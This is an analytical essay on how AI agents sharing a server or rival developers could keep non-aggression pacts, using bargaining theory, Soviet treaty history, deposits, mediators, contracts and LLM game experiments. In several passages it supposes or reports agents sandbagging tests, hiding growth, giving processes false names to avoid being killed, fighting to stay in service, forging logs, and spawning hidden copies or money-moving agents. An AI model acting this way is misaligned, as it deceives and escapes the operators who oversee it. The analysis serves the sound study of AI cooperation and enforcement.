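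Fast growth has a different effect when both parties are AI agents, because power shifts between them only when their relative strength changes. If A's chance of winning equals its share of all running copies, it has a 0.6 chance with 6 copies against 4, and the same chance with 12 against 8. Agents that receive the same upgrade at the same time may therefore grow enormously without creating a reason to fight.

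Agents from rival developers are more likely to overtake each other in turn, and these shifts in strength don't cancel out. Suppose the resource lasts three days and A's chance of winning is 0.6 on the first, 0.1 on the second and 0.6 again on the third. On the second day, B can get 170 by fighting but at most 150 from peace, because A will be strong again on the third day. B will therefore attack on the second day, and A, expecting this, will attack on the first.

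Powell's argument also requires that the winner of a fight can keep its gains, which is often untrue of software. If the operators restore the losing agent from a backup every night, A gains only today's 100 by winning in the two-day example. Fighting today is then worth 50 to A instead of 110, so A no longer has a reason to attack preventively. The danger is greater where an attack does lasting damage, for example by destroying the only copy of an agent or spending its money.

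An agent with a short task also has less reason to attack, since it has little future to protect. Many of today's agents probably fit this description. Longer tasks give agents more reason to fear a shift in power, but they also allow repeated dealings, which can help keep a pact in place.

Goldstein's point about focal points applies least to two AI agents. Agents on the same server all have files, processes and access rights, so "stay out of each other's directories" is an obvious boundary. Similar models may also settle on such a boundary without discussing it, just as many of Anthropic's agents chose the same branch name. Agents with very different designs, such as a trading program and a language model, might find this harder.

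### Copies, hidden growth and successors

Copying can shift power faster than almost anything available to a state. Suppose again that each agent's chance equals its share of the running copies, and that A has 6 copies today and B has 4. If B can start 50 more overnight, A's chance tomorrow will be 0.1, and in the two-day example A attacks. If B can run only 24 copies in total, A's chance will be 0.2 and peace is barely possible. The size of B's computing budget may therefore be a better predictor of whether a pact will last than B's behaviour so far.

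Growth that A can't see makes the calculation harder. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *u* that B will become strong enough to reduce A's chance to 0.1, and that otherwise nothing will change. Over two days, A attacks if *u* is above 0.8, and over three days if it is above 0.4. B has reason to hide its growth until it is too late for A to attack. If A knows this, seeing no growth shouldn't reassure it much. Goldstein points out that AI capabilities are hard to measure even for people who try. An agent that can recognise a test could also deliberately do badly on it.

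A successor can threaten a pact by being stronger than the agent it replaces or by not considering itself bound. A successor that doesn't consider itself bound is less of a threat than it first appears if it is no stronger and makes demands before it attacks. In the two-day example without a shift, A could take 60 today and still expect its fight value of 50 tomorrow from a successor that rejects the pact. A would get 110 in total, the same as from fighting now, and B's side would get 90, compared with 70 from fighting.

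A pact with one version of an agent is worth little unless the agent's operator also accepts it for later versions, because a successor might attack without warning. In the assurance game from the first section, A should refrain from attacking only if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Suppose A trusts the current B completely but thinks there is a 60% chance that B's operator will replace it, before the two agents choose, with a version that would attack. A should then attack, even though the current B would have kept its word.

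The prospect of being replaced could also give an agent its own reason to fight. Powell describes a faction that starts a war because victory would help it stay in power, even though the country would do better with a settlement. Suppose A cares only about what it controls itself, and expects its operator to always keep it in service if it wins but only half the time if it settles. A share *x* in a one-day deal is then worth 0.5*x* to A, while fighting is worth 50. A would demand all 100, but B would rather fight than give it more than 70. This applies only to agents that want to stay in service, and operators can avoid the risk by not making an agent's future depend on winning disputes.

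### Keeping a deal alive while power shifts

One remedy is for the rising side to compensate the other early. In the original two-day example, A gets at most 100 from peace and 110 from fighting. If B gives A something else worth between 10 and 30 today, both do better than by fighting. But B may have nothing to give yet, because its wealth comes later. And if B hands over something worth 20 while A can still attack, A can keep it and fight anyway, ending with 130 instead of the 120 it would get from peace. Someone both sides trust, perhaps an operator, would have to hold the compensation until the day is over.

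Another option is to slow the shift. In the three-day example, A attacks if its chance of winning drops from 0.6 to 0.1 overnight. If it drops to 0.4 on the second day and 0.1 on the third, peace is barely possible. B can give A all 100 on the first day and 70 on the second, which matches the 170 A would get by fighting. B keeps the other 130, more than the 110 it would get by fighting, so the rising side also gains from growing more slowly.

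Goldstein similarly recommends a cap on increases in AI capabilities. Between two agents, the cap would have to bind their operators, who decide when to upgrade them and how many copies to run. It would also have to cover growth that the other side can detect, or that side would have little reason to believe in it. Counting copies on a shared machine is fairly easy, but judging whether a new model is better at breaking into systems is much harder.

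The agents could also share the gains from growth. B has to share the source of its strength rather than promise future income, because it could break that promise as easily as any other. Suppose B is about to have 54 copies against A's 6. If B gives A the computing power for 6 of its copies, A will have 12 out of 60 and a chance of 0.2, which is enough for peace over two days.

This too has to happen at the right time. If A received the extra capacity before B had grown, it would have 12 copies against 4, and its fight value today would rise from 110 to 140. A provider that supplies both agents could avoid this by releasing the new capacity to them simultaneously.

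## Writing terms whose breach can be recognised and penalised

A cap on growth, or compensation withheld until the end of the day, helps only if the parties can detect a breach and make it unprofitable. Whether they can do either depends on how they write the terms.

### The clauses a pact needs

The *Treaty of Non-Aggression between the Soviet Union and Finland* (1932) has only nine articles but covers most of what a pact between agents would need. It protects a border fixed by an earlier peace treaty. Any act of violence against the other side's territory or political independence counts as aggression, even without a declaration of war. Each side promises to stay neutral if a third power attacks the other, and not to join any agreement openly hostile to the other side. A joint commission hears disputes, including those about whether either side has broken the pact.

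The three agents that share a server could write similar terms. The table compares loose wording with wording that someone could check against the server's activity log.

| Clause | Loose wording | Wording that can be checked |
|---|---|---|
| Protected things | Each other's work | Files in three named directories, the processes each account starts, and each account's access rights |
| Forbidden acts | Hostile behaviour | Deleting, changing, stopping or locking any of these without written consent |
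| Parties | The three agents | Everything that runs on behalf of the three users, including copies, helper programs and later versions |
| Duration | For the time being | Until the users agree on a language, or for 30 days |
| Exit | Any party may leave | 24 hours' notice to the other agents and the server's operator |
| Response to a breach | Appropriate measures | The operator suspends the account and restores the files |

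The parties clause is broad so that the Go agent can't start a helper program and let it delete the TypeScript agent's files. Applying the clause to later versions again depends on the operator's consent.

The response clause must also define what a victim may do. The pact forbids stopping another agent's process, so the TypeScript agent would breach it by stopping another agent's script that is deleting its files. A broad right of self-defence would let any attacker claim to be defending itself. A narrower rule could let a victim block the script and restore its own files, but leave any action against the attacker's other property to the operator.

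### Duration and exit

The Soviet–Estonian pact of May 1932 ran for three years from that August. It then renewed automatically for two years at a time unless a party gave notice six months before the term ended. If either party attacked a third state, the other could leave at once. In 1934 the two governments extended the pact to the end of 1945, and in September 1939 they reaffirmed it. The Soviet Union blockaded Estonia in June 1940 and occupied it within days.

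An exit clause lets a party that wants to leave without attacking do so without others mistaking its departure for a breach. A party that has decided to attack doesn't need one. On the server, 24 hours' notice would give the other agents time to make backups. It would also warn them that a fight might be coming, and if striking first gives an advantage, they may strike during those 24 hours. The operator could prevent this by suspending everyone's ability to delete files during the notice period.

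A party has good reason to want the right to leave at once if its partner attacks a third party. If the TypeScript agent deletes the Rust agent's files, the Go agent has learned how the TypeScript agent can behave, and may not want to be bound to neutrality while the Rust agent looks for help.

If a pact lasts only a short time, the parties can adjust the deal as their strength changes. But a pact of any duration doesn't solve the problem of shifting power unless something makes the stronger side keep its word.

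### Clear boundaries and matters of degree

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), asked people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He called such answers focal points. People settle on them because each expects the other to expect them.

Schelling used the same idea to explain limits in war. "No gas" stands out as a rule two enemies could agree on. They could in principle agree to use gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, but there are many such rules and no obvious reason to pick one of them.

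A ban on an act is also easier to police than a limit on an amount. Suppose two agents agree that neither will use more than half of a processor's time, but their measurements can be wrong by five percentage points. An agent that takes 54% is cheating, but the other can't prove it. If the other responds by taking a little more itself, the limit soon stops restraining either of them. If they instead agree not to delete each other's files, a reliable log shows whether either has done so.

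Some conduct has no obvious point at which it becomes a breach. An agent could flood a job queue on purpose to starve a rival, and the log might look the same as when Anthropic's agents flooded one without meaning harm. A pact can therefore set a separate limit on use that applies whatever the agent intended.

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) sets a measurable limit on harvesting for simulated agents that gather apples. The apples grow back faster when there are others nearby, so agents that strip an area bare hurt everyone. The contract charges an agent each time it takes an apple with fewer than four others within a distance of five. This is easier to apply than a rule against "overuse" because anyone watching can count the apples.

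Probing a rival's defences is another hard case. An agent that checks whether a rival's password works, but does nothing with the access, has not destroyed, seized or disabled anything, so it has not committed aggression as defined here, though it may be preparing to. A total ban on probing would be clear, but agents would lose a way to learn how strong their opponents are, and knowing this can prevent fights. The parties could allow probing only on an agreed decoy server and treat any attempt elsewhere as a breach.

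Terms about withholding help are harder still to write. If the Rust agent stops sharing a tool that the Go agent depends on, it may disable the Go agent as surely as deleting a file would. The Soviet–Estonian pact expressly forbade economic embargoes. A pact between agents should probably list the few shared services that nobody may cut off, rather than impose a general duty to help, which would make almost any refusal look like aggression.

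### Finding out who did it

On 26 November 1939, shells landed near the Soviet border village of Mainila. The Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, told Finland that seven shots from Finnish territory had killed four soldiers and wounded nine (*Note of M. Molotov, Commissar for Foreign Affairs*, 1939). Finland's envoy, Yrjö-Koskinen, replied the next day that the shots came from the Soviet side (*Note of M. Yrjö-Koskinen, Finnish Minister at Moscow*, 1939). Finnish border guards had recorded them at the time, and the sound indicated that the gun was 1.5 to 2 kilometres south-east of the explosions. He proposed a joint inquiry.

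The pact provided for such a dispute. According to *Documents concerning Finnish Soviet relations during the autumn 1939*, the two states had concluded a convention on conciliation in April 1932. On 28 November Molotov declared that the Soviet Union no longer considered itself bound. The next day, Yrjö-Koskinen asked for the conciliation commission to meet and offered neutral arbitration as an alternative. He received no answer, and Soviet troops invaded on 30 November. Historians have since concluded that the Soviets staged the shelling.

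Molotov's second reason for renouncing the pact was that Finnish troops stood 32 kilometres from Leningrad. He called their presence there incompatible with the treaty, though its articles set no limit on where either side could station troops. When Finland offered a mutual withdrawal, he objected that Soviet troops could not move back 20 to 25 kilometres without ending up in Leningrad's suburbs. A pact meant to cover preparations for an attack should therefore specify which preparations it forbids and how close forces may come, so that an accuser cannot choose the limit afterwards.

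Framing another party for a breach may be easier on a server than at a border, because an agent with administrator access can run a command from a rival's account or edit the log. Some of Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents gave their processes false names, although they did so to avoid being killed. Operators can make forgery harder by sending logs to a machine that no agent can alter and by giving each agent its own cryptographic key for signing commands. But a signature shows only whose key signed the command, and another agent may have stolen that key.

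The commission failed because it could not start work without Soviet cooperation. Agents could avoid this by giving an outside investigator permanent access to the logs when they sign the pact. They could also agree that refusing an inquiry counts as a breach.

### How much an alarm proves

Detectors make mistakes even without forgery. Suppose an agent breaks the pact in 5% of periods, and a monitoring program sounds an alarm in 90% of the periods with a breach and 10% of those without one. Out of 1,000 periods, 50 contain a breach, and the alarm sounds in 45 of them. It also sounds in 95 of the 950 periods without a breach. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32%, correspond to a real breach.

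The share of alarms that are genuine falls as the pact works better. If breaches occur in only 1% of periods, about 8% of alarms are genuine. An agent that attacked after every alarm would then almost always attack an innocent party, so pacts between agents that meet repeatedly need to allow some forgiveness.

A second detector helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. At the original breach rate, the chance that a breach is real is 32% when one detector sounds and 81% when both do. However, both sound for only 81% of breaches, while a single detector catches 90%. Two programs that read the same log are not independent, because a single false entry would set off both.

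How certain the parties need to be of a breach depends on how much harm the response would do if they were wrong. Saving a copy of the files after a false alarm does little harm, but deleting the suspect's only copy could do a great deal. A pact could therefore allow precautions after one alarm but require an investigation before any permanent action.

### Whether pacts between states reduced war

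Without a court to impose penalties, states have relied on milder ones, such as the damage to a government's reputation when it breaks a public promise. In 2010 the political scientists Michaela Mattes and Greg Vonnahme argued that non-aggression pacts work this way. They studied 75 pacts between states that might realistically have fought, and found that the pacts made military conflict less likely, though the effect weakened over time.

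Other researchers have found no effect, or the opposite effect. Krause and Singer reported in 2001 that major powers were more likely to start conflicts with their partners in non-aggression pacts than with states they had no alliance with.

Results like these are hard to interpret because states choose whether to sign. Yonatan Lupu and Paul Poast argue that rivals sign once their rivalry is over, to let other countries know. Suppose that half of 100 pairs of states are reconciling and have a 5% chance of war, while the other half are still hostile and have a 40% chance. If 40 of the reconciling pairs and 10 of the hostile ones sign pacts that have no effect, an average of 12% of the pairs with a pact will go to war, compared with 33% of the others, so the pacts will appear to have prevented most of the wars between states that signed them.

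The bias can also make pacts look less effective than they are. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union signed most of the treaties called non-aggression pacts, and both attacked states they had signed with. If aggressive states are especially keen to sign, pacts will look useless or harmful even if they restrain some of the parties.

Some research suggests that the content of an agreement matters. Long, Nordstrom and Baek argue in *Allying for Peace* that provisions for settling disputes peacefully, permanent organisations and non-aggression clauses should make peace between allies last longer. Stanford FSI's *Claims, treaties, and resolution of territorial disputes* describes a study by Schultz and Jones in which treaties that settled a border made later military conflict less likely. States broke simple non-aggression pacts more often, which the summary cites as a sign that treaties are not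 a major constraint.

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by starting many identical runs with AI agents, giving a pact to half of them at random and comparing the damage. This would also show whether reputation matters to an agent that keeps no memory of its last task.

### Making a breach cost more than it gains

A deposit is a more direct penalty. Each agent hands something valuable to a third party before the period starts and loses it if the alarm sounds. In the attack game, an agent gains 2 by attacking an opponent who refrains. With the detector above, an attacker loses its deposit 90% of the time and an honest agent 10% of the time, so attacking adds 0.8 times the deposit to an agent's expected loss. To offset the gain from attacking, the deposit must be at least 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5. With a deposit of 2.5, an honest agent loses an average of 0.25 a period to false alarms.

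At exactly 2.5, attacking and refraining are equally good against an opponent who refrains, and above 2.5 refraining is better. Refraining is also better against an opponent who attacks, because attacking would then gain only 1. A poor detector increases the drawbacks of this protection.

| False alarms in clean periods | Smallest deposit | Honest agent's average loss | Value of peace after the loss |
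|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.25 | 0.02 | 2.98 |
| 10% | 2.50 | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| 30% | 3.33 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 |

When the agents attack each other without a pact, each gets a payoff of 1. If the alarm sounds in more than 45% of clean periods, the agents do better without the pact, even though the pact would stop them from attacking.

If the deposit deters every attack, every alarm is false. The third party must still collect the deposit when an alarm is raised, because the agents would otherwise learn that alarms carry no penalty. Deposits can therefore work with a detector far too unreliable to justify a counter-attack.

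If the forfeited deposit goes to the other agent, honest agents pay each other for false alarms and lose nothing on average. But each agent then gains 2.5 whenever it can make the other look guilty, which gives it a reason to stage an incident like the one at Mainila. Giving the money to an uninvolved party removes that reward, but the agents then bear the losses in the table.

Deposits could also stop the loser of a lottery over an indivisible stake from fighting. In the shared-resource example, fighting would still be worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so with the same detector their deposits would have to be at least 62.5 and 37.5. Many agents have nothing worth that much to hand over. The principal could pay the deposit instead, which would give it a reason to supervise its agent. But the risk of losing the deposit would deter the agent only if it cared about its principal's money.

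### Mediators

A mediator avoids much of the detection problem by acting for the parties. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a third party that announces in advance how it will act for any agent that delegates its decision to it. In the attack game, the mediator could announce that it will refrain for both agents if both delegate, and that if only one does, it will attack on that agent's behalf.

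If B signs up with the mediator, A gets 3 by signing up too. If A stays out instead, the mediator attacks on B's behalf, and A gets 1 by attacking or 0 by refraining. If B stays out, A is never worse off for signing up, so neither has to trust the other.

The agents have to trust the mediator, which needs the power both to attack and to stop them from attacking on their own. On a server, it would be safer to give only a permissions system the right to delete files. Agents that can inspect each other's code may be able to make similar conditional commitments without a mediator.

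### Contracts that transfer rewards

A contract leaves the agents free to attack but changes their payoffs. If an attacker in the attack game has to pay 2.5 to an opponent who refrained, each ends up with 2.5. If both attack, their payments cancel and each gets 1. An agent therefore does better to refrain whether the other refrains (3 against 2.5) or attacks (2.5 against 1).

Christoffersen and colleagues start with a similar example where a fine of 1.5 turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which cooperation is always better. In their model, one agent proposes a contract and any other can veto it. They prove that if the agents can write detailed enough contracts and see everything that happens, every stable outcome has the highest possible total payoff. An outcome is stable if no agent would want to change its plan at any point in the game. Simpler contracts are enough when the result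 of a move always shows who departed from the plan.

They then trained groups of two, four and eight agents by trial and error in five simulated settings. Agents trained with contracts reached the best possible total in the prisoner's dilemma. In a harder setting, where someone has to clean a river before apples will grow, ordinary training with contracts worked less well as the groups got larger. The agents did better when they first practised under randomly chosen contracts and then learned which ones to propose and accept. With this method, contracts matched or beat a single controller trained to run all the agents in almost every complex setting.

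The gains may be very unevenly spread. In the proof, the agent that proposes the contract keeps the entire benefit, and the others do no better than without one. Letting several agents propose contracts can bring back bad outcomes, because one agent may choose a contract that improves what it would get by rejecting another agent's later proposal. The other agent then has to offer it more. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers, which may make the result fairer but reduce the total benefit.

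Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts and mediators with six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o. The models played four games in which each player gains by defecting. Each model proposed a contract or mediator, the models voted, and the winning proposal took effect. The average payoff was 0.07 with no mechanism, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

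Contracts did better partly because GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to hand their decisions to a good mediator. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which the more successful models gradually replaced the others, contracts and mediation both reached almost 1. One well-designed proposal was often enough for the whole group. Under contracts, however, a version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14, more than full cooperation would have given it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was sometimes too generous, averaged 0.56.

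These results suggest that contracts can make restraint worthwhile once someone can enforce them. In both studies, the software carried out every payment without error, and no agent could refuse to pay, fake a breach or attack the software. Christoffersen and colleagues say that their agents cannot "break" a contract.

A contract of this kind would also help when power shifts between agents. In the two-day example from the previous section, it could force B to pay A between 10 and 30 on the second day, which would leave both better off than fighting.

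### Who could enforce a pact between AI agents

The most obvious enforcer is the operator of a shared server, who can suspend accounts, restore files and keep logs out of the agents' reach. For agents on different systems, a cloud provider could cut off computing power, a developer could withdraw a model, and a court could order a principal to pay.

Each of these enforcers would have great power over the agents. An operator that can suspend every account can also favour its own agent, and a cloud provider may sell a model that competes with its customers'. The parties could divide the job, so that one organisation keeps the logs, another holds the deposits and a third decides disputes. It would then take more than one dishonest or compromised organisation to take an innocent party's deposit. Dividing the job would slow the response to a breach, so the operator should still be able to stop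 an attack in progress. An enforcer may also have to refuse some agreements, since the same kind of contract could enforce a price cartel.

Agents that act for rival states might find no enforcer strong enough. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union on 14 December 1939, two weeks after the invasion of Finland, but the war continued. A deposit would have helped, because the enforcer already holds the penalty when the breach occurs. But few powerful states would hand over anything valuable enough to deter them.

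Legal penalties are also weaker if agents will break the law for their principals. Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, imagines two leading AI companies considering an agreement to share their profits, so that neither has to neglect safety to stay ahead. One fears that the other's agent, built to enrich its shareholders, will create a second agent that secretly earns money and sends it directly to those shareholders. A court could not easily reach the money because it would never pass through the company. The agent might also corrupt the court. The first company doesn't sign the agreement because it expects this to happen.

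Even if a principal sincerely agrees to a non-aggression pact, its agent might start an unregistered copy to attack a rival, or move money so that none is left to pay a fine. O'Keefe proposes that both sides build their agents to follow the law, instruct them to treat the agreement as binding on them, and let a neutral inspector check that they have done so. The duty would cover every sufficiently advanced agent that a party trains, uses, deploys or benefits from.

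O'Keefe would also settle any ambiguity in favour of more restraint on the agents. On the server, an agent that couldn't tell whether a file belonged to a rival would have to leave it alone. He thinks such an agreement would still have gaps, but that companies would be much more willing to sign it.

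## Enforcing a pact through future dealings

Agents that have no trusted enforcer may still keep a pact if they expect to meet again, because either can punish a breach by attacking later. This threat works only if the agents care enough about those later meetings and the victim survives to retaliate.

### How patient the agents have to be

Suppose A and B play the attack game repeatedly, and each sees what the other did in the previous period. Their discount factor, *δ*, is what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth to them now. At *δ* = 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 if it comes next period and 2.43 if it comes a period later. Agents may discount the future because they are impatient or because their dealings could end. If the only reason is a 10% chance that each encounter is the last, *δ* is 0.9 and the agents meet 10 times on average.

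Suppose also that both use permanent retaliation, which game theorists call grim trigger. Each refrains until the other attacks, and then attacks in every later period. If A never attacks, it gets 3 every period, which is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) in total. If it attacks now, it gets 5 today and 1 in every later period, worth 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Refraining is at least as good if:

*δ* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

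The threat is believable because an agent whose opponent always attacks can do no better than attack too. For the same reason, constant fighting is also an equilibrium, however patient the agents are. Repetition makes the attack game more like the assurance game from the first section, in which each agent needs some confidence in the other. Suppose B will either use permanent retaliation or attack from the start. At *δ* = 0.5, A should start peacefully only if it is certain that B will too. At *δ* = 0.75, a 20% chance that B will start peacefully is enough, and at *δ* = 0.9, a chance of about 6% is enough.

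These figures apply if B notices an attack at once. If B took three periods to notice, A would collect 5 three times before any retaliation, and *δ* would have to be at least 0.79.

People respond to the prospect of further rounds roughly as this theory predicts. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó) ended laboratory games at random and found that a longer expected future significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour. Language models respond less consistently. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) entered two small models in tournaments with the attack game's payoffs. The models played mostly against fixed strategies and were told the chance that a match would end after each round.

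| Chance that the match ends | Discount factor | Gemini 2.5 Flash refrained | GPT-4o mini refrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

When the chance of another round is only 0.25, retaliation can't deter an attack. Gemini rarely refrained from attacking under that condition, but GPT-4o mini refrained more often than in any other. Successful players multiplied in these tournaments, and GPT-4o mini had died out by the third of five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and newer models may behave differently. Tewolde and colleagues found that all six models they tested defected every time in a game played only once.

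### When an attack can eliminate its victim

Suppose an attack on an unsuspecting opponent eliminates it with probability *s*. The attacker then has the field to itself and gets 4 in every later period. If the attack fails, both sides attack for good and get 1 each. The attacker can therefore expect 4*s* + (1 − *s*), or 1 + 3*s*, in each later period. Refraining is at least as good if:

*δ* ≥ 2/(4 − 3*s*)

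| Chance that an attack eliminates the victim | Smallest discount factor that deters it | Average number of encounters this implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 2/3 or more | None | None |

When *s* reaches two thirds, the attacker can expect 3 a period after the attack, the same as under peace, so it ends up ahead by the extra 2 it gained from attacking. Above two thirds, patience makes an attack more attractive. If elimination is certain, attacking is worth 3 more than peace at *δ* = 0.5 and 11 more at *δ* = 0.9, because a more patient attacker puts more value on the periods it will have to itself.

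*Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 1996) finds a similar effect in a more general model of conflict, in which the losses from conflict grow with how much the parties value the future, how much their resources could grow and how effective fighting is. All three would be high for an agent with a long task, a growing computing budget and administrator access.

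The reward for being the only survivor matters as much as the power to eliminate. *On the Nash Equilibria of a Simple Discounted Duel* (2023) models two players who can shoot each other but gain nothing directly from a kill. Holding fire is an equilibrium in this model, and it leaves both players better off than shooting. In the attack game, if a lone survivor got 1 a period instead of 4, the required discount factor would stay at 0.5 whatever the value of *s*. An operator could reduce the survivor's reward by refusing to give a missing agent's computing time to its rival.

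An agent could also keep a copy of itself on another machine that could retaliate even after an attack on the shared server. But a rival may find it hard to tell whether the copy is meant for retaliation or for a surprise attack.

### Known end dates

Suppose both agents know that their tenth encounter will be their last. Neither can later punish an attack made in the tenth, so both attack. In the ninth, each knows that the other will attack next time whatever happens, so restraint gains nothing and both attack too. The same reasoning, known as backward induction, applies to every earlier encounter, so both attack from the first.

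The server pact in the previous section could have this problem, because it lasts for 30 days at most. Automatic renewal or a random end date would help, as long as the agents expect to keep dealing with each other. A deposit would also work. If the agents can detect every attack and an attacker loses a deposit worth more than 2, neither will attack in the tenth period. An agent that attacked earlier would lose both the deposit and the peace that would have followed, so a single deposit held until the end protects all ten periods. The rules would have to let a victim retaliate without losing its own deposit.

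*New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (Seven, 2026) shows that a pact can hold even when the last round is known, if each agent must follow the same rule in every round. Permanent retaliation is then stable in the attack game if there are at least three rounds. Over three rounds, an agent facing permanent retaliation gets 9 by always refraining and 7 by always attacking. An agent that can count the rounds could get 11 by refraining twice and then attacking, so the result offers little protection against such an agent.

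When people know when a game will end, they often cooperate in the early rounds and stop as the end approaches. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) tested language models with the same payoffs but didn't tell them when the game would end. The models' average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15.

### Mistakes and forgiveness

Permanent retaliation is a poor rule for agents that make mistakes. If an accident or false alarm has a 5% chance of setting it off in each period, peace lasts about 20 periods on average and never returns. Milder rules let agents return to peace, but they deter attacks only if the agents put more weight on future payoffs than permanent retaliation requires.

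| Response to an attack | Smallest discount factor that deters attacks | What follows one accidental attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack for good | 0.50 | Permanent fighting |
| Both attack for two periods, then refrain | 0.62 | Two periods of fighting |
| Copy the other's last move (tit for tat) | 0.67 | The agents take turns attacking until another mistake |
| Tit for tat, but ignore 10% of attacks | 0.74 | Nine acts of retaliation on average |
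| The attacker refrains for one period while the victim attacks | 0.67 | One period of penance |

Payne and Alloui-Cros included the version of tit for tat that ignores 10% of attacks among their fixed strategies, because it can break a cycle of revenge. But if an agent ignored more than a third of attacks, even a perfectly patient opponent would do better by attacking it every other period.

Another weakness of permanent retaliation is that, once it starts, both agents would gain by agreeing to forget the attack and begin again. If they expect to do this, the threat no longer deters an attack. The penance rule avoids this problem because the victim gets 5 while the attacker makes amends, so the victim has no reason to skip that period. On a server, the attacker could make amends by handing over some of its computing time.

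A complete record of old offences may also make it harder to restore peace. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), groups of two or three agents played four games in which another round was very likely, and letting them recall more made them less inclined to cooperate. A pact could therefore set a date after which the parties may no longer cite an old breach to justify retaliation.

### Reputation and changes of identity

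Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can still keep a non-aggression pact if they can learn how a new partner treated earlier ones. Tewolde and colleagues explain that this works only if each agent sees enough of the other's past and expects to play further games. An agent's record may also need to show whom it attacked and what that victim had done, because otherwise an agent that punished an aggressor would look like an aggressor itself.

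Reputation can also deter one agent from eliminating another, because the remaining agents can punish the attacker. If they could hold the attacker's later payoff to 1, the required discount factor would return to 0.5.

Agents may not need to see a long record, but the proof of this in *Observations on Cooperation* (2020) doesn't cover the attack game. The paper proves that cooperation can be stable if players see at least two of a partner's past actions. They cooperate if they see no defections, defect if they see two or more, and sometimes cooperate if they see one. The proof covers only games in which defecting gains more against a defector than against a cooperator. In the attack game, attacking gains 2 against an opponent who refrains and only 1 against one who attacks.

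The experimental evidence is mixed. Tewolde and colleagues found that repeated play produced cooperation between models, but that it fell sharply when the models changed partners. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents gossiped about one another, and most models cooperated more as the discount factor rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.99. The effect was clearest in reasoning models.

None of this helps if an agent can escape a bad record by coming back under a new name. One remedy is to put newcomers on probation, during which the other agents restrict them so that each gets 1 per period instead of 3. An agent that attacks and then changes its name gains 2 today but loses 2 in each period of probation. At *δ* = 0.9, two periods are enough to deter it. Honest newcomers suffer the same loss, though, so a deposit returned after good behavior may be better.

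An operator with many agents can also have one attack while the rest keep clean records. An attack should therefore go on the operator's record as well as the agent's. This would also help with short-lived agents, because an agent that will shut down in an hour has little to lose, while its operator may stay in business for years. Like a deposit that the principal pays, a record for the operator would give it a reason to supervise its agents.

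### Language models in a repeated attack game

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four models play a game that ranks outcomes in the same order as the attack game but doesn't give them numerical values. In each period, the agents simultaneously chose to attack or do nothing. Any attack ended the game, which otherwise lasted ten periods.

In the baseline version, two agents played without knowing how long the game would last. In the other versions, a third agent joined, the agents were told that there were exactly ten periods, or they could send public messages. Each model played each version 20 times, for 320 games in total.

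| Games that ended in war | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |
| Wars that began in the first period | 51 of 52 | 59 of 65 | 60 of 80 | 33 of 34 |

Because an attack ended the game, the victim could not retaliate. An attacker gave up the chance of more peaceful periods but faced no punishment, so the experiment tests only part of the theory.

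Some of the increase with three agents arises because there is one more agent that might attack. If each agent had attacked independently and as often as in the baseline, about 71% of the three-agent games would have ended in war. The actual share was ten percentage points higher, which suggests that the agents also became more likely to attack. Sonnet, which never attacked in the baseline, accounts for most of this difference.

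The ranking alone doesn't support a backward-induction argument for attacking early when the end is known, although several models gave that argument in their private notes. Suppose payoffs add up over the periods, a finished game pays nothing more, and attacking a restrained opponent pays 3.5 instead of 5, which leaves the ranking unchanged. In the ninth period, an agent whose opponent refrains gets 3.5 by attacking, but 3 + 1 = 4 by waiting until both attack in the tenth. Peace could therefore last for nine periods, yet three quarters of the games with a known end finished in the first. The models may have applied a familiar argument without checking whether it fitted the game.

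### Whether messages keep the peace

Economists call messages cheap talk when they bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs. They shouldn't matter in an attack game played only once, where attacking is always better. In a repeated game, they could help agents settle on peace when both peace and constant fighting are equilibria.

Chupilkin concludes that communication reduced war by letting agents signal their intentions and build trust, but what the messages said can hardly explain the reduction. Agents chose an action and wrote a message in the same reply, and the other side could read the message only from the next period, so no agent had read a message when it made its first choice. Yet the number of games with a war in the first period fell from 51 in the baseline to 33 with messages. This accounts for the whole drop in the number of wars, since there was one war after the first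 period in the baseline and one with messages.

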